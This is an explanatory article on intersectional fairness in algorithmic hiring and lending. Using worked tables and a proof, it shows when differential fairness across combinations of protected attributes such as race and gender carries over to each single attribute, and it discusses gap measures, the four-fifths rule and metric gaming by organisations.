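# When fairness for every combination of protected attributes guarantees fairness for each attribute and subset

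## Protected attributes, their combinations, and how a gap between groups is measured

Group fairness is a family of standards for judging systems that make decisions about people, such as a company's hiring procedure or a model that scores loan applications. An auditor compares groups rather than individuals by computing the same statistic for each group, such as the share of applicants hired, and checking whether the results are close. Protected attributes, such as race or gender, define the groups. Unequal treatment based on these attributes is illegal or morally suspect. Monnier et al. (2026) describe the aim as preventing unjustified disparities across such groups.

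An auditor can check a system one protected attribute at a time, such as race, gender or age, comparing women with men and then Black applicants with white ones. The auditor can also compare every combination of attributes, so that Black women, white women, Black men and white men each count as a group. Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, call the groups in the one-attribute check "independent" and those in the combined check "intersectional". Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) point out in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* that a system can pass every one-attribute check and still treat some combination very badly. Some definitions are needed before asking the separate question of whether a system that passes the combined check must also pass the one-attribute checks.

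### Where the concern with combinations comes from

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw named this concern intersectionality. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), she objected to the "single-axis framework" of American discrimination law, under which courts could consider race or sex but struggled to consider both together. In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, five Black women challenged a system of layoffs by seniority. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a later recession. The court found no sex discrimination because the company had hired white women before 1964, and it would not let the plaintiffs combine a sex claim with a race claim. The court in *Moore v Hughes Helicopters* made the opposite mistake. Because the plaintiff had complained of discrimination as a Black woman, it refused to let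 her represent all women, and she could not use the company's overall figures on women and men. Crenshaw compared discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where an injury may come from one direction or from several at once. She argued that Black women sometimes suffer the same discrimination as white women or as Black men, sometimes both kinds together, and sometimes a kind that only Black women face.

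The idea entered work on algorithms around 2018. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) measured how accurately commercial software classified faces by gender for each combination of gender and skin type. Kearns and colleagues proposed fairness definitions that cover a very large number of overlapping groups. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) lists criteria that an intersectional definition should meet. Two of them are that it should protect every combination of attribute values, such as Black women, and that it should also protect single values, such as women.

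### Cells and marginal groups

Suppose a firm hires 350 of its 1,000 applicants. The auditor's list has two protected attributes, race and gender, each with two values to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Women | Men | Women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 80 of 400 (20%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 110 of 500 (22%) |
| White | 40 of 100 (40%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 240 of 500 (48%) |
| Black and white | 120 of 500 (24%) | 230 of 500 (46%) | 350 of 1,000 (35%) |

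A cell is a group of people who have the same value for every listed attribute. The four cells here are Black women, white women, Black men and white men. Each person belongs to exactly one cell. A marginal group shares values on only some of the attributes. One example is all women, whose total appears in the margin of the table. Each marginal group is a union of cells. The percentages are group rates. A group rate can be the share of a group that receives some outcome or another statistic for the group, such as how often a model wrongly flags its members.

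Whether a group is a cell depends on which attributes the auditor lists. If the list contains only race and sex, Black women are a cell. If the auditor adds age, in two bands, they become a marginal group made up of younger and older Black women.

Foulds and colleagues write the attributes as S₁, …, Sₚ and the set of all combinations as their product, A = S₁ × … × Sₚ. If the attributes have k₁, …, kₚ possible values, there are k₁ × … × kₚ cells. Marginal groups leave some attributes unspecified, which gives each attribute one more option, so there are (k₁ + 1) × … × (kₚ + 1) − 1 cells and marginal groups in total. The subtracted 1 is the case where every attribute is unspecified. The hiring table has 3 × 3 − 1 = 8 groups, made up of four cells and four marginal groups.

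The number of groups grows quickly as attributes are added. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, consider three yes-or-no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities. These combine into 2,592 cells and, by the formula above, another 11,447 marginal groups. Many of the cells may have very few members. *Intersecting Groups*, a page in the documentation of Fairlearn, a software library for measuring fairness, notes that some may be empty. An empty cell has no rate, so comparisons can only cover cells that have members.

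### The rate for women is an average

Nobody needs the raw totals to find the hiring rate for women. The rates for the two cells of women are enough, together with the share of women in each cell:

P(hired | woman) = P(Black | woman) × P(hired | Black woman) + P(white | woman) × P(hired | white woman)

= 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.24.

The vertical bar means "given", so P(hired | woman) is the probability that the firm hires an applicant, given that the applicant is a woman. By the law of total probability, the rate for any marginal group is a weighted average of the rates of its cells, where each cell's weight is its share of the group's members. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the average always lies between the lowest and highest cell rates.

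Only a fifth of the men are Black, against four fifths of the women, so the rate for men is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.46. This is 22 percentage points above the rate for women, although the difference between men and women of the same race is only 10 points. A comparison of all women with all men reflects both how the firm treats women and men of the same race and how the racial mix differs between the women and the men who apply. If the women had the same racial mix as the men, with the cell rates unchanged, their rate would be 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.36. The difference would then be 10 points, so the other 12 come from the difference in racial mix.

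Unequal weights are common in real data. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* cites graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where women tended to apply to more competitive departments than men did.

### Statistical parity

The simplest standard of group fairness is statistical parity, also called demographic parity, which requires every group to receive an outcome at the same rate. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes it as requiring that the people who receive a given classification have the same demographics as the population.

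The two versions are equivalent, as *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) shows for two groups. If N₁ women and N₀ men apply and the firm hires both at the same rate q, women's share of the hires is qN₁ / (qN₁ + qN₀). The q cancels, leaving N₁ / (N₁ + N₀), their share of the applicants. The hiring table fails both versions. The firm hired 24% of the women and 46% of the men, and women are half of the applicants but only 120 of the 350 hires, about 34%.

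Statistical parity is a contentious standard because it ignores qualifications. Fairlearn quotes an example from the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan in which a company hires at the same rate from two groups but selects diligently in the first and carelessly in the second. The company satisfies parity but hires far more unqualified people from the second group. Parity is still the natural place to start when working out how rates combine, because it requires only the counts in a table like the one above.

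### Three ways to state a gap

Rates are almost never exactly equal, so an auditor sets a limit and checks whether the gap stays within it. A joint guarantee limits how differently the system treats any two cells, and a marginal guarantee does the same for marginal groups. For example, a joint guarantee might be that no two cells' hiring rates differ by more than 30 percentage points, which the hiring table just meets. The matching marginal guarantee for gender would be that women's and men's hiring rates differ by no more than 30 points.

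The limit in that example applies to the difference between rates. With more than two groups, the difference gap is the largest rate minus the smallest, which is also how Fairlearn computes it. Among the four cells, the gap is 50 − 20 = 30 points.

A ratio gap is the smallest rate divided by the largest, which for the cells is 20/50 = 0.40. A ratio of 1 means parity, and a lower ratio means a wider gap. This is easy to get backwards, so *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* (Yeh, Metevier and colleagues, 2024) reports one minus the ratio, here 0.60. Differential fairness, which Foulds and colleagues proposed, limits the ratio between any two cells' rates to at most e^ε for every outcome.

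The remaining measure compares each group with the whole population rather than with another group. The firm hires 35% of all applicants, so Black women are 15 percentage points below the population rate and white men are 15 points above it. Himmelreich and colleagues treat a limit on this difference as the typical definition of fairness in the literature on algorithms.

| Gap | Among the four cells | Women and men | Black and white applicants |
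|---|---|---|---|
| Difference (largest minus smallest rate) | 30 points | 22 points | 26 points |
| Ratio (smallest over largest rate) | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Largest distance from the population rate | 15 points | 11 points | 13 points |

The choice between a difference and a ratio matters most when rates are low. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts reoffending and wrongly flags 2% of Black people and 1% of white people. The difference is one percentage point, but Black people are twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. One minus the ratio of the smaller rate to the larger equals the difference divided by the larger rate. Since no rate exceeds 1, a limit on the ratio also limits the difference, while a limit on the difference barely limits the ratio. Yeh and colleagues therefore recommend the ratio unless the difference suits the application better. They also asked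 five sets of authors who had used one of the two measures why they chose it. All five had used the difference because earlier work did.

However, the ratio changes when one counts rejections instead of hires. The firm rejects 80% of Black women and 50% of white men, so the ratio is 0.625 for rejections, compared with 0.40 for hires. The difference is 30 percentage points in both cases.

A cell's distance from the population rate depends on the makeup of the population. If ten times as many white men had applied, and the firm had still hired half of them, the population rate would have risen to about 47%. Black women would then be 27 points below it instead of 15, even though no cell's rate had changed. However, the population rate always lies between the lowest and highest cell rates, so the largest distance is at least half the difference between those two rates and at most the full difference.

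American employment regulators have long compared groups by the ratio of their hiring rates. Under their four-fifths rule, a rate below 80% of the rate for a more favored group counts as evidence of adverse impact. In June 2026, however, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the federal guidelines on employee selection, which contain the rule, adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination. The agency that enforces Title VII has since asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

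Auditors in New York City already measure gaps for both single attributes and combinations under the city's rule for automated hiring tools. Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* explains that a bias audit must divide each category's selection rate by the highest rate of any category, for sex alone, for race and ethnicity alone, and for combinations such as Black women. An audit may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

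### From the cells to every smaller set of attributes

In the hiring table, every gap is smaller among the marginal groups than among the cells, whichever measure the auditor uses. One table does not prove that this holds in general. A guarantee is inherited if any limit that holds for all the cells must also hold for the groups defined by any smaller set of the attributes. This is equivalent to the measured gap never rising when one drops an attribute. If the gap never rises, the marginal groups satisfy any limit that the cells satisfy. Conversely, if every limit carries over, one can set the limit equal to the gap among the cells, and the gap among the marginal groups cannot exceed it.

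Foulds and colleagues wrote that, under their definition, protection for single attributes "follows automatically" from protection for the combinations. *Differential Fairness* (Islam, Keya and colleagues, 2023), a longer journal version of that work, describes the aim as criteria that behave sensibly for any subset of the attributes.

The result needs a proof, even though the rate for women is only an average of rates already within the limit, because a narrower guarantee can fail when an attribute is dropped. In the hiring table, women and men of the same race differ by 10 points, but women and men overall differ by 22. A 10-point limit on the gap within each race therefore doesn't carry over to the overall gap. The joint limit of 30 points does, because it covers any two cells, including Black women and white men, who share neither attribute.

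## Why a guarantee for combinations should also protect each attribute

Foulds and colleagues ask five things of a definition of fairness that deals with combinations:

- **A.** It considers several protected attributes.
- **B.** It protects every combination of their values, such as Black women.
- **C.** It still protects single values, such as women.
- **D.** It protects minority groups, which often suffer most from discrimination.
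- **E.** It corrects systematic differences between groups instead of building them into new decisions. This assumes that the differences come from structural oppression, meaning disadvantages that a society's institutions create and maintain.

More than one definition can meet all five, and Foulds and colleagues leave the choice among them to legal, political and contextual considerations.

Criterion C is needed because some definitions of fairness can protect every cell without protecting women as a whole, even though every woman belongs to a cell. Subgroup fairness, which Kearns and colleagues proposed, multiplies each group's distance from the population rate by the group's share of the population, and requires the result to be at most γ. Suppose a firm hires 40% of women and 60% of men, whatever their race, and the four cells are the same size. The population rate is 50%. Each cell is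 10 points away from that rate and makes up a quarter of the population, so it scores 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025. Women as a whole are also 10 points away, but they are half of the population, so they score 0.05. If γ is 0.03, every cell meets the requirement even though women as a whole do not.

Kearns and colleagues meant their definition for large collections of overlapping groups, so this happens only if an auditor lists the cells and nothing else. Foulds and colleagues accept that subgroup fairness can meet both B and C when the list also includes the marginal groups. An auditor can therefore meet C either by checking women directly or by using a definition under which women inherit the guarantee for combinations. The arguments from law and averaging support protecting women as a group, and those from cost and manipulation support doing so by inheritance.

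### The law protects each attribute in its own right

Disadvantaging people for being women is wrong, and usually illegal, whatever their race. When a hiring system passes an audit by race and gender, people will take this as evidence that it doesn't disadvantage women. The audit misleads them if a system can pass while women fare much worse than men.

American employment guidance has long compared groups by one attribute at a time. In *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and four other federal agencies told employers to compare men with women, and each racial or ethnic group with the one that has the highest selection rate. In one example, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The four-fifths rule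 then indicates adverse impact only for American Indians, whose rate is 75% of the white rate. Employers did not have to compare combinations such as white women and Black men, although they had to keep records, and the apparent exclusion of a combination could suggest discrimination. An auditor who checked only combinations, using a definition of fairness that does not also guarantee fairness for each attribute, could miss the disparities that the agencies told employers to look for.

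The weak point is the assumption that group rates matter legally. The guidance interprets the same guidelines that the Office of Legal Counsel found to rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. According to the Justice Department's summary, employers could be liable for unequal outcomes whatever their likely intent, which pressured them to discriminate by race. If the law forbids only intentional discrimination, a gap between women's and men's hiring rates is not in itself illegal.

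That would weaken the legal argument in the United States without removing it. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the opinion doesn't amend Title VII and leaves in place private and state-law claims over disparate impact (practices that harm one group more than another, even without intent). Another National Law Review article reports that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule for November 2026 rescinding interpretive parts of the guidelines, and that the agency expected no effect on how other agencies apply them. The moral argument doesn't depend on these legal developments. Even someone who objects only to intentional discrimination has reason to check the rates for women and men, since a large gap can be evidence of intent.

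### If no cell fares worse, women cannot fare worse

For group rates, if the fairness definition works properly, protecting every cell of women also protects women as a whole, so separate protection for women adds nothing. How a group fares depends only on how its members fare, and every woman belongs to exactly one cell. If no two cells differ by more than some limit, women cannot fare worse than men by more than that limit. For example, a firm that hires 30% of each cell hires 30% of women and 30% of men, whatever the racial mix of the applicants.

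*Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (2020) derives this for statistical parity and for equal opportunity, which compares selection rates among qualified people only. In *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*, Stewart (2022) proves similar results for systems that score people, and sees them as a reason to focus on the cells once one knows which attributes matter. On this view, a fairness definition is faulty if it can be met in every cell but violated for women as a group. In the example above, the 20-point gap between women and men was visible in the cells' hiring rates, but weighting by size hid it.

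The argument is based on the assumption that a group's treatment consists only of how each member is treated individually. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that this misses much of what happens in networks and rankings, where unfairness can arise from how people are connected and compared. For instance, a recommendation system may concentrate visibility on people who already have plenty and further marginalize a peripheral community.

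Some harms of this kind really do break the argument. Suppose a firm forms two teams of three:

| | Members |
|---|---|
| Team 1 | Black woman, Black man, white man |
| Team 2 | white woman, Black man, white man |

An auditor wants to know what share of people have no teammate from their own group. If the groups are the four cells, the rate is 100% in every cell, which is perfect parity. If the groups are women and men, the rate is 100% for the two women and 0% for the men. No average of the cell rates could produce 0%, because they are all 100%.

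Averaging failed here because the outcome changed along with the groups. The check on cells counted a person as isolated if no teammate shared both their race and their gender, while the check on gender counted them as isolated only if no teammate shared their gender. If the auditor instead records one outcome for each person, such as having no teammate of the same gender, the rates are 100% for both cells of women and 0% for both cells of men, so the check on cells finds the problem and averaging works again. The argument therefore holds whenever each person's outcome stays the same however the auditor draws the groups. It doesn't cover harms that no individual record captures, such as a stereotype about women or a community's loss of political influence, but no comparison of group rates would detect those, whether it used cells or marginal groups.

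### Fewer groups to check

Protecting every group separately takes a lot of work because there are so many groups. By the formula given earlier, p attributes with K values each produce K^p cells, and counting the marginal groups as well brings the total to (K + 1)^p − 1.

| Yes-or-no attributes | Cells | Cells and marginal groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 26 |
| 5 | 32 | 242 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,048 |

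Each extra yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of cells and roughly triples the total number of groups. If we ought to protect all of these groups, and each separate check takes computing time and adds a constraint to model training, inheritance saves a lot of work. With ten attributes, a guarantee for 1,024 cells also covers the other 58,024 groups. Foulds and colleagues describe the benefits of inheritance as "mainly practical".

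The groups that remain to be checked are the hardest to check because they are so small. If 10,000 applicants are spread evenly over the 1,024 cells, each cell has about ten members, and one more hire moves its rate by about 10 percentage points. One more hire among the 5,000 women moves their rate by 0.02 points. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) warns for this reason against just treating each combination as a new protected attribute. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) adds that confidence intervals for such small groups, meaning the ranges of values compatible with the data, are often too wide to support any conclusion. Ferrara, whose thesis includes that paper, reports that the violations standard measures flag in small groups are often essentially noise. An auditor who can't establish the guarantee for the cells can't use it to conclude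 that the marginal groups are treated fairly.

The auditor also needs to check combinations of attributes directly. *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (2022), by Molina and Loiseau, notes that unfairness on a single attribute is easy to estimate, but checking each attribute separately doesn't ensure fairness for combinations.

An auditor can also check the largest groups directly. Ten yes-or-no attributes give only 20 groups that share one value and 180 that share two, and in the even example each of these 200 groups has about 2,500 members or more. These checks are easy enough to do without relying on inheritance. Inheritance is more useful for the 57,824 marginal groups that share between three and nine values, which an auditor is unlikely to examine one by one.

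Stewart makes a different objection, that equality across the cells is sufficient but not necessary for equality on each attribute. Requiring it rules out some systems that treat women like men and Black applicants like white ones. This is a drawback for someone who cares only about criterion C, but for anyone who also accepts B, the audit ought to rule those systems out.

### Splitting groups to hide a gap

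An organization that audits itself may be able to choose how finely to break down its results. A finer breakdown contains more information about who gets hired, so it shouldn't make the organization look better, but without inheritance it can. In the earlier example, the firm's largest score under subgroup fairness was 0.05 when it reported by gender alone. If it reports only the four cells of race and gender, the largest score is 0.025. If it adds an age band that splits every cell in half without changing the rates, the score drops to 0.0125. Throughout, the firm hires 40% of women and 60% of men. Under a measure with inheritance, the firm can't improve its score by reporting only a finer breakdown. The difference between the highest and lowest hiring rates, for example, stays at 20 points at every step, and would grow if one of the new attributes revealed a wider gap.

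However, an inherited measure is open to the opposite trick, which is to drop data on group identity. In the hiring table, the difference falls from 30 points to 22 if the firm stops recording race. Himmelreich and colleagues require a fairness metric to be "incentive compatible", so that people who try to improve their score have no reason to do something perverse. For example, a metric shouldn't show more fairness merely because someone dropped data on group identity, or more unfairness merely because someone sampled more people from a group. An inherited measure can fail the first of these tests.

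The drop can be much larger. Foulds and colleagues give an example of university admissions, with figures adapted from a study of kidney stone treatments. The highest rejection rate among the four combinations of race and gender is about 4.5 times the lowest, but the ratio between the two genders is about 1.26. The differential fairness parameter ε therefore falls from 1.511 to 0.2329 when race is left out. A university with these figures could look much fairer by deleting the race column, without changing any decisions.

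Read literally, the two requirements are incompatible. Inheritance means that the gap never rises when an attribute is dropped, and the rule about dropped data means that it never falls. The gap would therefore stay the same even after every attribute was dropped. Everyone would then be in one group, whose gap with itself is zero, so the measure would be zero for every system.

Giving up inheritance wouldn't help, though, because any measure that ever finds a gap must fall at some point as attributes are removed until none remain. Dropping an attribute can also improve scores on the metrics that Himmelreich and colleagues propose. Their stricter metric is the level of accuracy a model reaches for every group, after allowing for sampling error. Suppose a model classifies about 70 of 100 Black women correctly, and about 90 of 100 people in each of the other three groups defined by race and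 gender. By their formula, the metric is about 0.62. If the auditor drops race, the model is correct for about 160 of 200 women, and the metric rises to about 0.75. Their experiments didn't test this, because they kept the attributes fixed. They trained models on growing samples of benchmark datasets, which tests whether a metric discourages collecting more records.

Someone other than the organization could set the list of attributes before the audit, so that the organization can't drop one. New York City's rule for automated hiring tools already does this.

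This reply also weakens the original argument, because a firm that can't change the list can't add attributes to hide a gap, so inheritance is no longer needed to stop it. But the argument still applies to whoever writes the list. Suppose a city requires audits by gender and later switches to the cells of race and gender to protect Black women. Under subgroup fairness with the same γ, the city would accidentally loosen the limit on the gap between women and men. Adding an attribute never loosens an existing limit if the measure is inherited. The regulator then only has to set a minimum list, since firms can't improve their scores by volunteering more attributes.

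Deciding what belongs on the list is hard. *Intersectional Fairness* (2023) notes that no clear rule determines how finely to divide a population. Stewart argues that nobody can settle the relevant groups in advance, and borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen. People who wear size 8 shoes have no particular reason to see themselves as a group, but they might if size 8 shoes became nearly impossible to find. A regulator can set the list for one audit and reconsider it before the next. The scores from the two audits are then not directly comparable, since an inherited measure may rise only because the list has grown.

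A fixed list is also useless without the data. The EEOC (2026) has proposed ending the EEO-1 to EEO-6 reports, in which employers, unions and others give the government figures by race and sex. Islam and colleagues point out that websites may not know their users' gender or race. Himmelreich and colleagues say privacy can be a good reason not to collect such data, but they object to organizations that avoid collecting it to protect their scores.

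### Whether parity is the right aim

All four arguments assume that gaps between group rates are worth limiting. The inframarginality objection denies this when groups differ in merit or risk. Islam and colleagues trace it to Simoiu and colleagues, who hold that fairness means applying the same cutoff to everyone's risk score. A hiring rate depends on applicants far from the cutoff as well as the marginal ones who barely meet it, so rates can differ widely even when every group faces the same cutoff.

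Foulds and colleagues describe a firm that hires every applicant who scores at least 10.5 on a test. Scores in each of two groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the average is 10 in one group and 12 in the other, so the firm hires about 31% of the first group and 93% of the second. If the test measures job ability equally well in both groups, Simoiu and colleagues would see nothing unfair in this. Foulds and colleagues call the result clearly unsatisfactory because they presume that the two groups are about equally capable of doing the job.

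The first disagreement is about whether measured differences in merit are real. Foulds and colleagues argue that unfair conditions often distort them. For example, poverty, chronic stress and poor access to health care can keep students from performing to their potential. Islam and colleagues point to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its developers counted a new arrest as a new crime, so any bias in policing became part of the risk that the tool predicts. These are good reasons to distrust many scores, but they don't show how much of the gap on any particular test is due to distortion.

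Some people are less qualified today because of past injustice, and even a perfectly accurate score wouldn't settle whether an employer or university should help to repair it. Foulds and colleagues separate predicting performance from deciding who gets a place, and argue that an accurate prediction needn't lead to a fair decision. Himmelreich and colleagues are wary of what this approach can require. If 3 of 10 applicants in one group and 6 of 10 in another are qualified, a firm that knows exactly who they are can reach parity only by rejecting qualified people or hiring unqualified ones. The incentive requirement that Himmelreich and colleagues propose also rules out metrics that reward making such errors knowingly. They suggest requiring a model to work well enough for every group, instead of equally well.

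The philosopher Youjin Kong criticizes parity from the other side, arguing that it takes too little account of structural oppression and may not do enough to correct it. Islam and colleagues broadly agree but defend parity as a starting point.

The two sides of this dispute disagree mostly about what to guarantee, and either kind of guarantee, if it holds for every cell, also holds for the marginal groups. A single cutoff for all four cells is also a single cutoff for women and men. If a model is at least 70% accurate for every cell, it is at least 70% accurate for women overall.

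Foulds and colleagues attempt a compromise with "bias amplification," a more conservative measure that subtracts the ε of past decisions from the ε of the algorithm. Suppose the cells are equal in size and the hiring rates are as follows.

| | Black women | White women | Black men | White men | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past decisions | 20% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Algorithm | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 40% |

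Among the cells, the highest rate is twice the lowest in both rows, so ε is ln 2, about 0.69, before and after, and the algorithm's amplification is zero. Between women and men, however, the rates were equal before and differ by a factor of two after, so the amplification is 0.69. A limit on amplification among the cells therefore doesn't carry over to individual attributes, even though differential fairness does.

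### How much inheritance proves

Some very poor definitions are inherited. Suppose a regulator required only that every cell have a hiring rate above zero. Every marginal group would also have a rate above zero, so the guarantee is inherited, but a firm that hired 1% of Black women and 50% of white men would pass. To exclude cases like this, a definition must also meet criteria such as D and E, or Himmelreich and colleagues' rule against holding disadvantaged groups to a lower standard of fairness.

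Inheritance, meaning that fairness for every combination guarantees fairness for each attribute and subset, isn't strictly necessary, since an auditor with enough data and time can check every marginal group directly. Learning that a definition lacks inheritance is more informative than learning that it has it. Without inheritance, if someone adds race to an audit and checks only the combinations of gender and race, the audit can miss a gap for women that exceeds the limit.

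The test also gives no reason to choose between limiting differences and limiting ratios. Foulds and colleagues note that removing the weighting by size could repair subgroup fairness for minority groups, although it would give up the statistical guarantees that come with the weighting. The remaining limit on each group's distance from the population rate would be inherited. They chose ratios because of the connections to the four-fifths rule, privacy and economics.

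## The proof for differential fairness

Differential fairness applies to any procedure that takes data about a person and produces an outcome, such as a model that approves or refuses loans. Foulds and colleagues call the procedure a mechanism and write it as M(x), where x is the person's data. The mechanism is ε-differentially fair if

e^(−ε) ≤ P(M(x) = y | sᵢ, θ) / P(M(x) = y | sⱼ, θ) ≤ e^ε

for every outcome y, every distribution θ in a set Θ, and every pair of cells sᵢ and sⱼ that both have positive probability under θ. The fraction is one cell's rate for the outcome divided by another's. If ε is 0, all the rates must be equal. If ε is ln 2, about 0.69, one cell's rate can be at most twice another's.

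Because the limit covers every outcome, the rarer outcome often determines ε. The firm in the earlier example, which hires applicants who score above a test cutoff, hires about 31% of one group and 93% of the other, a ratio of about 3. It rejects 69% of the first group and 6.7% of the second, a ratio of 10.35, so ε is ln 10.35 = 2.337. An auditor who looked only at hires would calculate ε as 1.11.

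The distribution θ describes the pool of applicants, including how common each cell is and, for example, what credit scores its members have. The same lending rule can produce different approval rates in different pools, so Θ contains every pool the auditor considers plausible, and the limit must hold in each. Suppose the cells' approval rates run from 40% to 50% in one pool and from 20% to 30% in another. The largest ratios are 1.25 and 1.5, so ε is ln 1.5, about 0.41. The ratio of 50% to 20% does not affect ε because those rates come from different pools. Foulds and colleagues typically assume a single distribution. An auditor with a table of past decisions can use its frequencies.

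The positive-probability condition excludes empty cells, which have no hiring rate. If no Black women over 60 apply this year, the firm's ε doesn't measure how it would treat them next year, unless Θ includes a pool in which they do apply. A cell with members but no hires still counts, and its hiring rate is zero. If the firm hires anyone from another cell, no finite ε is large enough. This is one reason Islam and colleagues also offer smoothed estimates.

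### The four-fifths rule as a value of ε

A ratio of 0.8 between two hiring rates corresponds to ε = −ln 0.8 = ln 1.25 = 0.2231. Foulds and colleagues present their definition as an extension of the four-fifths rule to combinations of attributes, with an adjustable limit instead of a fixed one.

An ε limit of 0.2231 matches the four-fifths rule exactly only if the auditor ignores unfavorable outcomes. A firm that hires 90% of one cell and 80% of another passes the rule, with a ratio of 0.89. But it rejects 10% of the first cell and 20% of the second, so ε is 0.69. Any system with an ε of at most 0.2231 passes the four-fifths rule, but many systems that pass have a larger ε.

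The EEOC projected in its agenda that its rescission of the guidelines containing the rule would take effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review. The rescission wouldn't affect the proof, which works for any value of ε.

### The proof, step by step

Islam and colleagues call the result the intersectionality property. If a mechanism is ε-differentially fair for a list of attributes, it is also ε-differentially fair, with the same ε and Θ, for any smaller non-empty set of those attributes. The hiring table from the start illustrates each step. The firm hired 20% of Black women, 40% of white women, 30% of Black men and 50% of white men.

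**Rewrite the definition using logarithms.** Choose one outcome and one distribution. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference, ln(p/q) = ln p − ln q, and it is greatest when p is the largest cell rate and q is the smallest. If that pair is within the limit, every other pair is too. The requirement therefore becomes

ln(largest cell rate) − ln(smallest cell rate) ≤ ε.

For hires in the table, this is ln 0.50 − ln 0.20 = 0.92.

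**Write each marginal rate as an average.** Let d be a marginal group, such as women, and let e run over the values of the dropped attributes, here Black and white. Then

P(y | d) = Σ P(e | d) × P(y | d, e).

The weights P(e | d) are the share of women who are Black (0.8) and the share who are white (0.2), and they give the 24% rate found earlier.

**Replace every cell rate with the largest one.** This can only raise the average or leave it unchanged:

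0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.40 ≤ 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.50 = (0.8 + 0.2) × 0.50 = 0.50.

Once every term contains the same rate, the individual weights don't affect the result, because they always add up to 1. Replacing every cell rate with the smallest one shows in the same way that the average is at least 0.20. The men have different weights, 0.2 and 0.8, but these also add up to 1, so their rate, 0.46, must lie between 0.20 and 0.50 too.

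**Compare the marginal groups.** The largest marginal rate is no higher than the largest cell rate, and the smallest is no lower than the smallest cell rate. Logarithms keep numbers in the same order, so

ln(largest marginal rate) − ln(smallest marginal rate) ≤ ln(largest cell rate) − ln(smallest cell rate) ≤ ε.

In the table, ln 0.46 − ln 0.24 = 0.65, which is below 0.92. The argument holds for every outcome and every distribution in Θ, so the marginal groups meet the full definition.

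The proof works no matter which attributes the auditor drops, or how many. If a loan model is ε-differentially fair for gender, race and nationality together, it is also ε-differentially fair for gender and nationality, and for gender alone. The same proof works for the four-fifths rule because it handles each outcome separately. If the rule holds between every pair of combinations of gender, race and nationality, it also holds between women and men.

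### What the proof assumes

Like the earlier 30-point limit, ε has to cover every pair of cells, including pairs that share no attribute value. The marginal rates must also describe the same people as the cell rates. If an auditor computes the cell rates from last year's applicants and the gender rates from this year's, the gender rates aren't averages of those cell rates.

Everyone in a marginal group must also belong to exactly one cell, or the weights don't add up to 1. Missing data can easily break this assumption. Suppose a firm hires 30% of every cell of race and gender, but some applicants leave the question about race blank:

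| | Race stated | Race not stated | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 30 of 100 (30%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 35 of 200 (17.5%) |
| Men | 30 of 100 (30%) | none applied | 30 of 100 (30%) |

An auditor who leaves out people with a blank for race when comparing cells finds an ε of 0. The ε for gender, computed from everyone, is ln(30/17.5) = 0.54. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the cells left out half of the women. If the auditor treats "not stated" as another value of race, the women who left the question blank form a cell with a hiring rate of 5%. The ε for the cells then rises to ln 6 = 1.79, which is above the ε for gender.

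The proof still holds when some cells are empty, because empty cells have zero weight and any marginal group with members has at least one cell with members. It also holds for continuous attributes, such as exact age, with integrals replacing the sums.

The theorem doesn't require race and gender to be independent or the cells to be similar in size. It applies whether the mechanism follows a fixed rule or makes random choices. The same argument covers other statistics that average in this way. For example, Gohar and Cheng mention an extension to false positive rates by Morina and colleagues, and *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) reuses the proof for a different definition. A separate theorem by Islam and colleagues concerns confounders, such as the department a student applies to.

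### University X

Foulds and colleagues test the theorem on a case where pooling the groups reverses the direction of a gap. Their admissions example, whose results appeared earlier, starts from these counts:

| Admitted | Gender A | Gender B | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) | 315 of 357 (88.2%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) | 247 of 343 (72.0%) |
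| Both races | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) | 562 of 700 (80.3%) |

The university admits gender A at a higher rate within each race, but gender B at a higher rate overall. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of a population disappears or reverses when the parts are combined. The reversal happens because about 75% of gender A applicants belong to race 2, which has the lower admission rate, compared with 23% of gender B applicants.

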